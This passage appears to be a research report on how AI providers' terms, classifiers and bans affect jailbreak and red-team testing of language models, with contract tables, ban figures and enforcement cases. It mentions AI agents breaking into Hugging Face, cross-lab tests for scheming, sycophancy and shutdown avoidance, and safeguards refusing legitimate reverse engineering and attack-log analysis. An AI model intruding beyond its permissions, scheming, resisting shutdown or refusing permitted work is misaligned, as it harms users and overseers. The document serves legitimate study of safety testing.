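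A paid account largely removes this risk. Google does not use prompts or responses from paid services to improve its products, and it gives customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK the same protection on the free tier. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promises not to use a business customer's content to develop its services unless the customer explicitly agrees.

Grading an unreleased model's outputs can also breach that model's terms. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow Google Cloud customers to test preview models but not to disclose the outputs to a third party without Google's written permission. Sending those outputs to another company's judge model is arguably a disclosure. Google exempts paid previews and a list of models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, when customers use them through its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

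**Training the classifier (act four).** The classifier learns from the outputs of A, B and C together, so the team has to satisfy the strictest of the three contracts. If one of the models is Claude and the training data includes its text or grades, the team needs Anthropic's prior authorization. To avoid needing it, the team can remove Claude's text, but if Claude was the judge, people or a permissively licensed model would have to grade the transcripts again. OpenAI's exception would cover the classifier at this stage, and the Gemini API terms would matter only if the classifier competed with Google's service.

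In act five, the team publishes the data and the classifier. OpenAI's exception stops applying once the classifier is published, so the team would have to show that the classifier does not compete with OpenAI. Under Anthropic's terms, publishing the transcripts might count as supporting an attempt to train a competing model, because anyone could use them to train one. The team could argue that supporting an attempt means helping a particular person who is making one. A licence that forbids such training would strengthen that argument, but it would also restrict how other researchers could use the data.

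OpenAI also forbids business customers from using its name on their websites or media without prior written permission. Taken literally, the rule would stop the university from naming OpenAI on a web page about the study. It appears under the heading "No Publicity" and also covers logos and marketing materials, so OpenAI probably wrote it to prevent implied endorsements. OpenAI has a separate sharing and publication policy, which the team should check before releasing transcripts.

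| Act | Relevant clause | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claude writes the attacks | Anthropic's bans on circumventing other services' guardrails and finding vulnerabilities | Uncertain without provider B's agreement; probably no breach with it, or if the team runs B itself |
| 1. An OpenAI model writes the attacks | Ban on "unsolicited safety testing" | Uncertain without an invitation |
| 1. Gemini writes the attacks through the API | Google's prohibited-use policy; the additional API terms protect only Google's safety features | Probably no breach of the additional terms; the team must check the policy |
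| 3. Model C grades the replies through a paid account | Competitive-use clauses | Probably no breach |
| 3. Gemini grades Claude's replies on the free tier | Anthropic's ban on supporting others' attempts to train competing models | Risky outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK |
| 3. Another company's model grades replies from a Google Cloud preview | Google's ban on disclosing outputs to third parties | Probably a breach without written permission, unless Google exempts the model |
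| 4. The team trains the classifier on any Claude output | Anthropic's ban on training any AI model on outputs | Breach without prior authorization |
| 4. The team trains it only on OpenAI outputs | Section 3.3(e) and the Permitted Exception | No breach while the team keeps the classifier to itself |
| 4. The team trains it only on Gemini API outputs | Google's ban on developing competing models | Probably no breach, if the team left search grounding off |
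| 5. The team publishes a classifier trained on OpenAI outputs | Section 3.3(e), without the exception | Breach if the classifier competes with OpenAI |
| 5. The team publishes transcripts containing Claude's replies | Anthropic's ban on supporting others' attempts to train competing models | Probably no breach, but the clause is unclear |
| 5. The team publishes outputs from a Google Cloud preview | Google's ban on disclosing outputs to third parties | Breach without written permission, unless Google exempts the model |

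## Who has lost access, and for what?

Providers have cut off or restricted rival companies, suspected copiers of their models, and people reverse engineering their own televisions. There are few public cases of an independent tester losing an account for attacking a model, and most of those are anonymous.

### From detection to appeal

Anthropic's enforcement begins with its Safeguards Team, which runs detection and monitoring systems. Anthropic also acts on user reports, at least for services covered by the EU's Digital Services Act, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

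The automatic systems include classifiers, which sort requests by subject and react mainly to cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's usage policy allows customers to look for flaws in systems they own, but a classifier processes only the task, so it cannot tell who owns the system, as Cornelißen points out in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026).

Providers' mildest response is to block an answer or pass the request to another model. When a classifier flags a request to Fable or Opus 5.5 as cybersecurity, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reruns it on the older Opus 4.8. The session then stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back. Anthropic warns in its documentation that penetration tests (simulated break-ins) and security exercises trigger this "frequently, often on the first request". It describes the switch as routing, "not an account flag".

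The switch to Opus 4.8 leaves the account in good standing but can spoil an experiment. Suppose a tester sends 200 security prompts to Opus 5.5 through Claude Code, and the tenth triggers the switch. If the tester doesn't notice, nearly all the results published as Opus 5.5's will come from Opus 4.8.

If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access". Throttling means slowing the rate at which an account can send requests. Anthropic doesn't promise to warn users first, and it doesn't state which violations lead to which measures. A researcher therefore can't know in advance whether one successful jailbreak would lead to a warning or a closed account.

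If OpenAI suspends a university's access instead of asking the university to suspend one student's, colleagues who had nothing to do with the test also lose access. Ending the contract is harder because section 11 limits the grounds on which either party can do so, but a suspension is enough to stop an experiment.

AI companies used to be inconsistent about explaining enforcement to users and letting them appeal. When Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies in March 2024, they found that only Google and Inflection, a chatbot developer, gave users any reason for enforcement. They found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, which makes an image generator. By early 2025, Anthropic was publishing figures on appeals.

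Even when an appeal succeeds, the user has usually already lost access. In a cross-model study, losing one account can also affect the results from other providers. If the team used the closed account to run its judge model, it has to wait for the appeal or regrade every provider's replies with a different judge.

### Anthropic's figures on bans

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months. It reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 for the first half of 2025.

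| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | About 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | About 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | About 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | About 11% |

Anthropic does not break these totals down by reason, so they do not show how many testers it banned. Testers are probably a tiny fraction. Anthropic has described one reselling network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so closing one such network could add more bans than there are jailbreak researchers.

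Part of the increase may also come from Anthropic counting bans for more kinds of violations. In August 2025, it attributed the bans to violations of its usage policy. By January 2026, it also listed violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions.

The success rate of appeals more than tripled in 2026, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that its reviewers became more willing to correct them. Anthropic reversed about 42,000 bans on appeal. Only 3% to 5% of bans lead to an appeal, and the reversals don't include wrongly banned users who never appealed.

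Anthropic also has a financial reason to be careful about enforcement. Customers whose use violated its rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate comes from Anthropic's IPO filing, in which the company warned that tighter restrictions could slow its growth. A large customer may get a phone call before being suspended, but a doctoral student who spends $200 on a jailbreak study doesn't have that leverage.

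### Researchers and artists in 2024

Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions "in the course of public interest research" at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check what the researchers did, which clause the companies invoked or whether anyone got an account back. The paper also describes OpenAI's enforcement as "often lax", but many researchers still hesitated to test its models.

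The one case described involves Midjourney. Reid Southen, an artist, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", meaning it could produce near-copies of existing images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or justification. It gave no refunds, and the cost of the lost subscriptions quickly reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account.

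Southen co-wrote the paper, so this is the user's account, and the paper does not include Midjourney's. It reports that Midjourney changed its terms to add penalties for this type of research, including suspension and legal action. The passage it quotes covers users who knowingly infringe someone's copyright or other intellectual property and cost the company money as a result. Midjourney tells them that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

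That clause does not mention research, but copyright testers have to generate near-copies to show that the model produces them, and doing so on purpose could count as knowing infringement. Unlike jailbreaking, this testing doesn't require bypassing any safeguard.

OpenAI's best-known warnings to testers came in September 2024, just after it released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering and hid most of that reasoning. Ars Technica reported that OpenAI emailed users who tried to make the model reveal its hidden reasoning, accusing them of trying to circumvent safeguards and threatening to withdraw their access to the model. Marco Figueroa, who managed bug bounty programmes for generative AI at Mozilla, said he received the email after a series of jailbreaks. Other users said they were warned just for asking about the model's reasoning.

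OpenAI had given several reasons for hiding the reasoning, including competitive advantage. The warnings therefore protected a commercial secret as well as a safeguard, and testers could not tell from the email which of the two had prompted it. OpenAI explicitly banned extracting "protected reasoning" two years later.

### Anthropic cuts off its competitors

In June 2025, after news outlets reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's access to Claude. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, cited limited computing capacity and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He did not accuse Windsurf of breaking a rule. The purchase fell through. Windsurf's leaders joined Google, and the rest of the company merged with Cognition, another developer of programming software.

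Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic announced the decision on 1 August, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5. Anthropic cited the clause against using Claude to build a competing product. Its spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service".

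The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* summarises WIRED's report that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through developer access and was systematically comparing it with its own models. The tests covered coding and creative writing. They also included prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation, to which a safe model should respond carefully or not at all.

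OpenAI's Hannah Wong replied that evaluating other companies' systems "to benchmark progress and improve safety" was standard in the industry. Wong called Anthropic's decision disappointing but said OpenAI respected it, and pointed out that OpenAI had not restricted Anthropic's access.

The two companies were partly talking about different things. Anthropic complained about engineers using a coding tool, while OpenAI defended comparing models. Crouse reports that OpenAI denied using Claude to work on its own code. If that is right, Anthropic's case depends on treating the comparisons as a step in building GPT-5. If OpenAI's engineers did write code for GPT-5 with Claude, the breach is much clearer. OpenAI could also have used Claude for both, and the public statements don't establish what happened.

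Anthropic said it would continue to give access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". Crouse writes that Anthropic would allow OpenAI access for those purposes, but The Decoder notes that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify. The two companies did publish a joint evaluation of each other's models later that month.

Anthropic made the promise in a statement to the press and did not add it to its terms. The promise also let Anthropic decide where safety evaluation ends and product development begins, which was what the companies disagreed about. A university team has a better claim to be doing safety evaluation than OpenAI had, because it isn't about to launch a rival model, but nothing in its contract makes the promise binding.

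In January 2026, staff at xAI found that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several companies. In a memo quoted by VentureBeat, xAI co-founder Tony Wu told them that, according to Cursor, this was "a new policy Anthropic is enforcing for all its major competitors". The article links the cut-off to the same competitive-use clause. The memo is a second-hand account of Anthropic's reasons, and the policy it describes is based on who the customer is rather than on anything xAI's staff had done. If Anthropic applies such a policy, a safety team at a rival company would lose access through Cursor along with the rest of the company.

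### The distillation accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said this violated its terms of service and its regional restrictions, since it does not sell commercial access to Claude in China.

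| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the developer was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against a rubric, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents that use tools and computers, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agents that write code and coordinate tools |

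DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounts for about four fifths. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It said it was highly confident in all three attributions but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify much of this. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

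OpenAI made a similar complaint that month. It told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

Distillation on this scale is commercial copying and has little to do with adversarial testing, but the methods for catching it can still affect testers. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy customer could reach, so a limit on each account would not have stopped the campaigns. Anthropic instead looks across accounts for large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at one narrow ability.

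A jailbreak study produces traffic similar to DeepSeek's. Suppose a university team tries 500 harmful requests with ten attack methods on 26 models and has Claude grade every reply. That makes 130,000 nearly identical grading requests, close to the total Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, and rubric-based grading was among the tasks in that total. The team's requests would come from a single account in the university's name, which should help to distinguish them. Spreading them over several accounts would remove that advantage.

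Anthropic also uses systems to detect prompts that ask Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, because a developer can train a model on the output. Safety researchers also use such prompts to study a model's reasoning.

Anthropic says it has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it calls the routes people most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, which helps to catch people who copy models and move from one provider to the next. A false alarm at one company could also count against a cross-model testing team at another, although Anthropic has not said that it shares information about individual researchers.

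### Suspected weapons research

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had cut off a group of researchers whose behaviour had raised alarms about possible biological weapons work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. They were suspected of wanting Claude's help with the research itself, whereas a red teamer who asks for the same help wants to know whether the model will refuse.

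A tester and someone with a real project can send identical prompts, but they usually act differently afterwards. The tester typically records the answer and moves on to an unrelated question, while the other person asks for more detail about the step that failed. A provider that reviews the whole history before closing an account is more likely to tell them apart than one that relies on a single flagged prompt.

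### The television case and the wider blocks

In autumn 2026 a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything became popular with people who wanted to modify their own electronics. It lets programming agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex take apart firmware, the software built into a device. Owners used it to put new operating systems on smart televisions and to revive gadgets that manufacturers had abandoned.

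A security researcher who posts on X as log4j used Codex on a 2025 Samsung television and published the work. Two days later, on 23 October, OpenAI closed the researcher's account for "Cyber Abuse", according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). The researcher lost about $500 in credit and insisted they had used the account only to reverse engineer their own device locally, never to find or exploit vulnerabilities.

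The ban on reverse engineering in OpenAI's terms covers OpenAI's own services, not a television. On 26 October Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". He added that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem. On 3 November, 11 days after closing log4j's account, OpenAI restored it and emailed an apology, saying it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. The email did not mention reverse engineering or any change in policy.

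Another user said on 12 October that OpenAI had banned their four-year-old account after they tried to use the tool with Codex, according to VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026). On 2 November, a developer reported getting a "Cyber Abuse" warning after a security review of their own code. As of 10 November, OpenAI had not said how many accounts it had restricted.

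The reports about Claude concern refusals. Koebler (2026), in *Reverse Engineer Anything*, describes users whose requests set off "safety checks", including one who wrote that "Claude is refusing to decompile anything". Decompiling means turning a finished program back into readable code. Cornelißen found complaints from as early as September, including one from someone analysing a network driver for their own 3D printer. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*, the restrictions also affect "legitimate developers and basic troubleshooting tasks".

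Koebler sees the restrictions as large AI companies protecting large device makers from their own customers. Matt Brown, a penetration tester who uses AI to analyse devices, offers a less conspiratorial explanation. VPNLab.io reports that every block Brown had seen on reverse engineering fell into the "cyber" category, and that he thinks AI companies set strict filters because they are under pressure not to help criminal hackers. Gogineni's remark about decision boundaries and OpenAI's apology both fit Brown's explanation better. OpenAI also concedes in its Codex documentation that "legitimate cybersecurity or unrelated activity can still trigger a safeguard".

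Koebler also mentions the closure of Decomp.wtf, a tool for decompiling games with AI. Its author said the decision followed objections from others in the decompilation community, not pressure from an AI company, so it does not belong among the enforcement cases.

Safeguards can block security work even when the user keeps their account. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Claude, but Claude's safeguards treated many of the attack logs as attacks and refused the requests. 凤凰网 reports that Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines and used it to reconstruct about 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Brown is buying hardware for the same reason, complaining that the big companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model".

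These people were using a model for security work on a television, a printer or a set of logs, not testing whether Codex or Claude itself would misbehave. Their cases are still relevant to a jailbreak study, which has a weaker legal position and whose prompts look worse. If OpenAI's systems misclassified work on a television as cyber abuse, they could easily make the same mistake with 5,000 prompts written to get harmful answers.

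### How few cases concern testing a model

| What the user was doing | Case | Reason the provider gave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Southen at Midjourney, by March 2024 | None, according to Longpre and colleagues | Repeated suspensions |
| Testing a model | Users probing o1-preview, September 2024 | Trying to circumvent safeguards | Warnings |
| Comparing models as a competitor | OpenAI at Anthropic, August 2025 | Building a competing product | Access withdrawn, with a promise about safety evaluations |
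| Copying a model, allegedly | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February 2026 | Breach of the terms and regional restrictions | Tighter detection and verification |
| Weapons research, allegedly | Unnamed researchers at Anthropic, September 2026 | Alarming behaviour | Access withdrawn |
| Security work with a model | log4j at OpenAI, October 2026 | "Cyber Abuse" | Account restored after 11 days |

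Southen is the only named independent tester in these cases who lost an account for testing the model itself, and that test was about copying images, not jailbreaking. The anonymous suspensions that Longpre and colleagues mention may include jailbreak studies, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell. The six cases are too few and too different to show which company enforces its terms most strictly.

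Published jailbreak studies far outnumber known bans. Longpre and colleagues alone cite about 20 studies of attacks and weaknesses in released models. Many researchers avoided the risk of a ban by attacking Meta's Llama models on their own computers, and others tested OpenAI's models during the period of lax enforcement. The number of studies suggests that providers tolerated much testing that their terms prohibited, but it can't be used to estimate a particular team's chance of losing its account.

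The cases that become public are probably unusual. log4j could describe the ban to an audience on X, where other users took up the complaint and an OpenAI engineer replied publicly. VPNLab.io's report doesn't say whether the user banned on 12 October, for much the same activity, ever got the account back. A dispute between two famous companies also attracts more journalists than a graduate student's suspension does.

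Researchers may also keep quiet if they depend on a provider's models for other work and don't want to embarrass the provider while an appeal is pending. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence also leaves out anyone the terms had already deterred, because they spoke to people who had chosen to do safety research. A researcher who drops a jailbreak study after reading the usage policy has no warning or ban to report.

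Other distortions make enforcement look harsher than it is. Banned users describe their conduct as innocent, and providers seldom discuss individual accounts, so the public often hears only the user's side. OpenAI's apology supports log4j's version of events, but most such stories never get confirmation from the provider. News of a reversal can also spread more slowly than news of a ban. Cornelißen described the television case on 11 November without mentioning that OpenAI had restored the account eight days earlier.

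Providers could answer much of this themselves. If Anthropic broke down its 11.4 million bans by clause, readers could see how many were for violating the prohibition on jailbreaking and how many of those were reversed on appeal. Anthropic would still have to work out which banned users were researchers, and researchers have little reason to identify themselves before something goes wrong.

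## Who ends up able to test which models?

The large providers forbid most jailbreak testing in their standard terms, but they let some outsiders do it by agreement. Government institutes and a few evaluation organisations can test models before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off. They depend on the provider for this access and may need its approval to publish. Academics with ordinary accounts can choose their own research questions and publish without the provider's approval, but they have no permission to attack the model.

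| Tester | Models and safeguards within reach | Who chooses the tests | Who can stop publication | If access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Released and some unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards removed | The institute, within the access the company agrees to give | Depends on the agreement | Ordinary accounts only, under the standard terms |
| Contracted evaluator, such as METR | Released and some unreleased models, sometimes with internal information | The evaluator, within the agreed scope | The company, if the agreement requires its approval | No early testing or internal information |
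| Rival laboratory | The other company's released models, with some safeguards relaxed by agreement | Each laboratory | Depends on the agreement | No permitted comparison, and possibly no account |
| Member of a verified-access programme | Selected models with fewer cybersecurity or biology safeguards | The member, for approved work only | Nobody has to approve it under the programmes' published guidance | Standard safeguards return |
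| Academic with an ordinary account | Released models with all their safeguards | The academic, within the usage policy | Nobody in advance | The study stops unless another account holder can lawfully finish it |
| User of a downloadable model | The weights and the refusals trained into them | The user | Normally nobody | The user keeps the copy, subject to the licence |

### Government institutes and contracted evaluators

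Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among its outside testers. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own. External evaluators work through the API, and Anthropic does not store prompts or replies for those who are eligible. This makes the test questions less likely to end up in a later model's training data.

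Government institutes have also had access to models with weaker safeguards than customers get. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had given the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. Anthropic said the same month that it had let the UK and US institutes test several configurations of its system, from unprotected to fully protected.

If a public model refuses a question about a toxin, an academic can't tell whether the model could have answered it. An institute with access to the unprotected version can put the question to that version first, then count how often an attacker gets the same answer out of the protected one. But the institutes had this access by voluntary agreement, so a company could offer less of it for the next model.

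Evaluators who learn more from a company may have less freedom to publish. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because the company had shared sensitive information with METR. METR added that this was not true of any other report on its website. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that there are many questions about the field's independence.

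### The dispute over talking to METR

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, writing that the case concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organisation.

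In an open letter on 8 October, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired denied mishandling sensitive information. Korbak wrote on X that the only reason he heard for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keeping it possible to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

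OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

These accounts are partly compatible. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR, and he could still have told METR something that a policy forbade. OpenAI did not say publicly what information the three had shared or which policy they had broken, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair.

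Whoever is right, the dispute shows how much an evaluator inside a company relies on the company's staff. METR needed people at OpenAI to explain what the agents had done and which records existed. If employees think they could lose their jobs over their answers, they may send every question to the legal department, so the evaluator may never learn what they would otherwise have said. The three researchers wrote that this was already happening, and that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak and operate" as they used to. They had just left the company and had an interest in the outcome.

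OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in controlling what its staff pass to evaluators, since a company that cannot do so might let fewer evaluators in. The dismissals came after METR had published its report, so they did not suppress that investigation, though they may affect the next one.

### Two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's released models through the API, and both published their results on 27 August. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters that would have interrupted the tests, but left the models' training unchanged.

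OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It found that they were good at following a developer's instructions over a conflicting user message, but resisted jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined much less often and got more answers wrong. In tests for scheming, meaning covertly working against the user or developer, neither company's models were consistently better.

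Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviors such as sycophancy, willingness to help with misuse and attempts to avoid shutdown. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help simulated users with harmful projects. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree.

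Some of these findings were unflattering to the company that published them, which makes them more credible. OpenAI reported that Claude invented fewer facts than its own models, and Anthropic praised o3. Still, each company chose its own tests, knew that the other was about to publish too, and had a reason to be polite if it wanted a second round.

The results were also slightly out of date because the exercise did not cover Claude Opus 4.1 or GPT-5, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released earlier in August. By then Anthropic had also withdrawn OpenAI's general access to Claude over the competitive-use clause, so the agreement between the safety teams evidently did not protect the rest of the company's access. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, told TechCrunch that the withdrawal was unrelated to the exercise.

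The exercise showed that two competitors could waive their restrictions within weeks when both wanted to. That is encouraging for a university, but each company could offer the other access to its own models in return, and a university has no model that OpenAI wants to test.

### What verified access permits

Security professionals can apply to verified-access programmes, in which providers reduce some safeguards for approved users. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, also called Daybreak, has two.

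| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans; up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans; up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure such as power grids |
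| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults on an eligible paid plan | Defensive work such as malware analysis and patch validation |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, vulnerability research |

In these programmes, "red teaming" means using the model to test the security of computer systems, not testing the model itself. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the usage policy "still applies in full" to every member, including its ban on jailbreaking. OpenAI also keeps its usage policies in force and limits Daybreak to systems that customers own, operate or have explicit permission to test, so having a ChatGPT account does not entitle a customer to use Daybreak to test OpenAI's model.

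Applicants for Red Team Access must confirm that they use background checks, company-controlled devices and sign-in methods that resist phishing. A company's own red team must also show that it runs a serious security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Testing firms can qualify with an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A university may apply as an organisation, and its IT security staff might qualify as an in-house red team. But a computer science group that studies how language models fail doesn't fit any category well.

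Anthropic gave some reasons for refusing applicants in an earlier October version of its guidance. It considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days.

An independent researcher can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but no higher tier through the ordinary application process. Daybreak Blue requires identity verification and a physical security key, and it leaves GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, on standard safeguards. Only Daybreak Red reduces Astra's refusals. Approved customers must also switch Daybreak on, so two teams with the same approval could get different refusal rates from the same model if one forgot to do so. Papers should report whether it was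 on.

Programme members can learn about a model's safeguards without attacking the model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, is the same underlying model as the generally available Fable 5.2. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. A security team with access to both could run its normal work on each and estimate how much of it the public safeguards block. But by default Anthropic limits the cyber programme to work on the member's own code, products and infrastructure, so a team that wanted to publish a general benchmark should ask Anthropic first.

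The limits on client work could also obstruct cross-model testing. Suppose a company hires a security firm to attack its chatbot, and the firm wants Claude to write the attacks. Besides its tier, the firm needs Anthropic's approval to serve customers. If it is approved as a managed service, the client may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, not Claude's raw output. The client might want all 2,000 attack prompts to rerun after fixing the chatbot, but the firm may be unable to hand them over. OpenAI does not let customers use Daybreak for outside clients and directs them to a separate partner programme.

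Organisations take on extra legal risk in OpenAI's programme. Under the participant addendum in use in August 2026, customers must cover third parties' claims arising from any use of their credentials that violates the addendum, and the normal limits on their liability do not apply. OpenAI exempts government entities that cannot lawfully agree to this, which might help a state university but not a private one. OpenAI can also end a customer's access without a refund if it considers this necessary to protect its services or business.

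Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its programme normally requires Anthropic to retain participants' data to monitor for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. A tester who wanted to keep a set of questions secret from Anthropic would therefore be worse off as an ordinary programme member than as an external evaluator with zero data retention.

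### Biology and research credits

Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program that offers vetted biologists advanced capabilities, including access to Mythos 5.2. Joining the cyber programme does not change the biology safeguards, so a team studying both fields would need both approvals. OpenAI described a similar scheme when it released GPT-5 in 2025. It would give selected life science customers a less restricted version after reviewing their security controls, but that version would still block content about making weapons.

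This programme is also meant to let biologists do biology. It lets an approved virologist ask about viruses, but a safety researcher wants to find out whether an unapproved stranger could get the same answer. The researcher therefore needs to test an ordinary account rather than a programme account.

Someone testing through an ordinary account may not be testing the model they selected. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the older Opus 5. An academic who asked Fable 5 about toxins and published the answers as Fable's would have been describing the wrong model. A tester can make the same mistake with Claude Code's cybersecurity switch.

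Providers also offer academics free or discounted use. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution can register a laboratory for a special plan, and any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Applicants must pass a biosecurity screening, and Anthropic judges proposals partly on the researchers' credentials and the likely impact. The scheme does not cover unreleased or experimental models. These grants do not change what researchers may ask the models.

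Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that researcher-access programmes are a poor substitute for independent access because the programmes represent few parts of the research community, have too little funding and are not independent of the companies' interests. The $50,000 grants address the funding complaint fairly well, but Anthropic still picks the recipients.

A bug bounty comes closer to what a jailbreak researcher needs, because it authorises attacks on the model. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited experienced red teamers to look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in the area of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic chose the subject, and newcomers had to apply for an invitation. A researcher could not have used this permission to test whether Claude gives worse medical advice in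 Swahili.

### Where the tester lives

Location can rule out a tester before the other conditions matter. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from giving anyone access in violation of its rules on supported regions. If a researcher in Beijing borrowed the account of a colleague in Boston, both would therefore be in breach. The colleague could run the tests and publish the results, but the researcher would have to trust that the colleague had run them properly.

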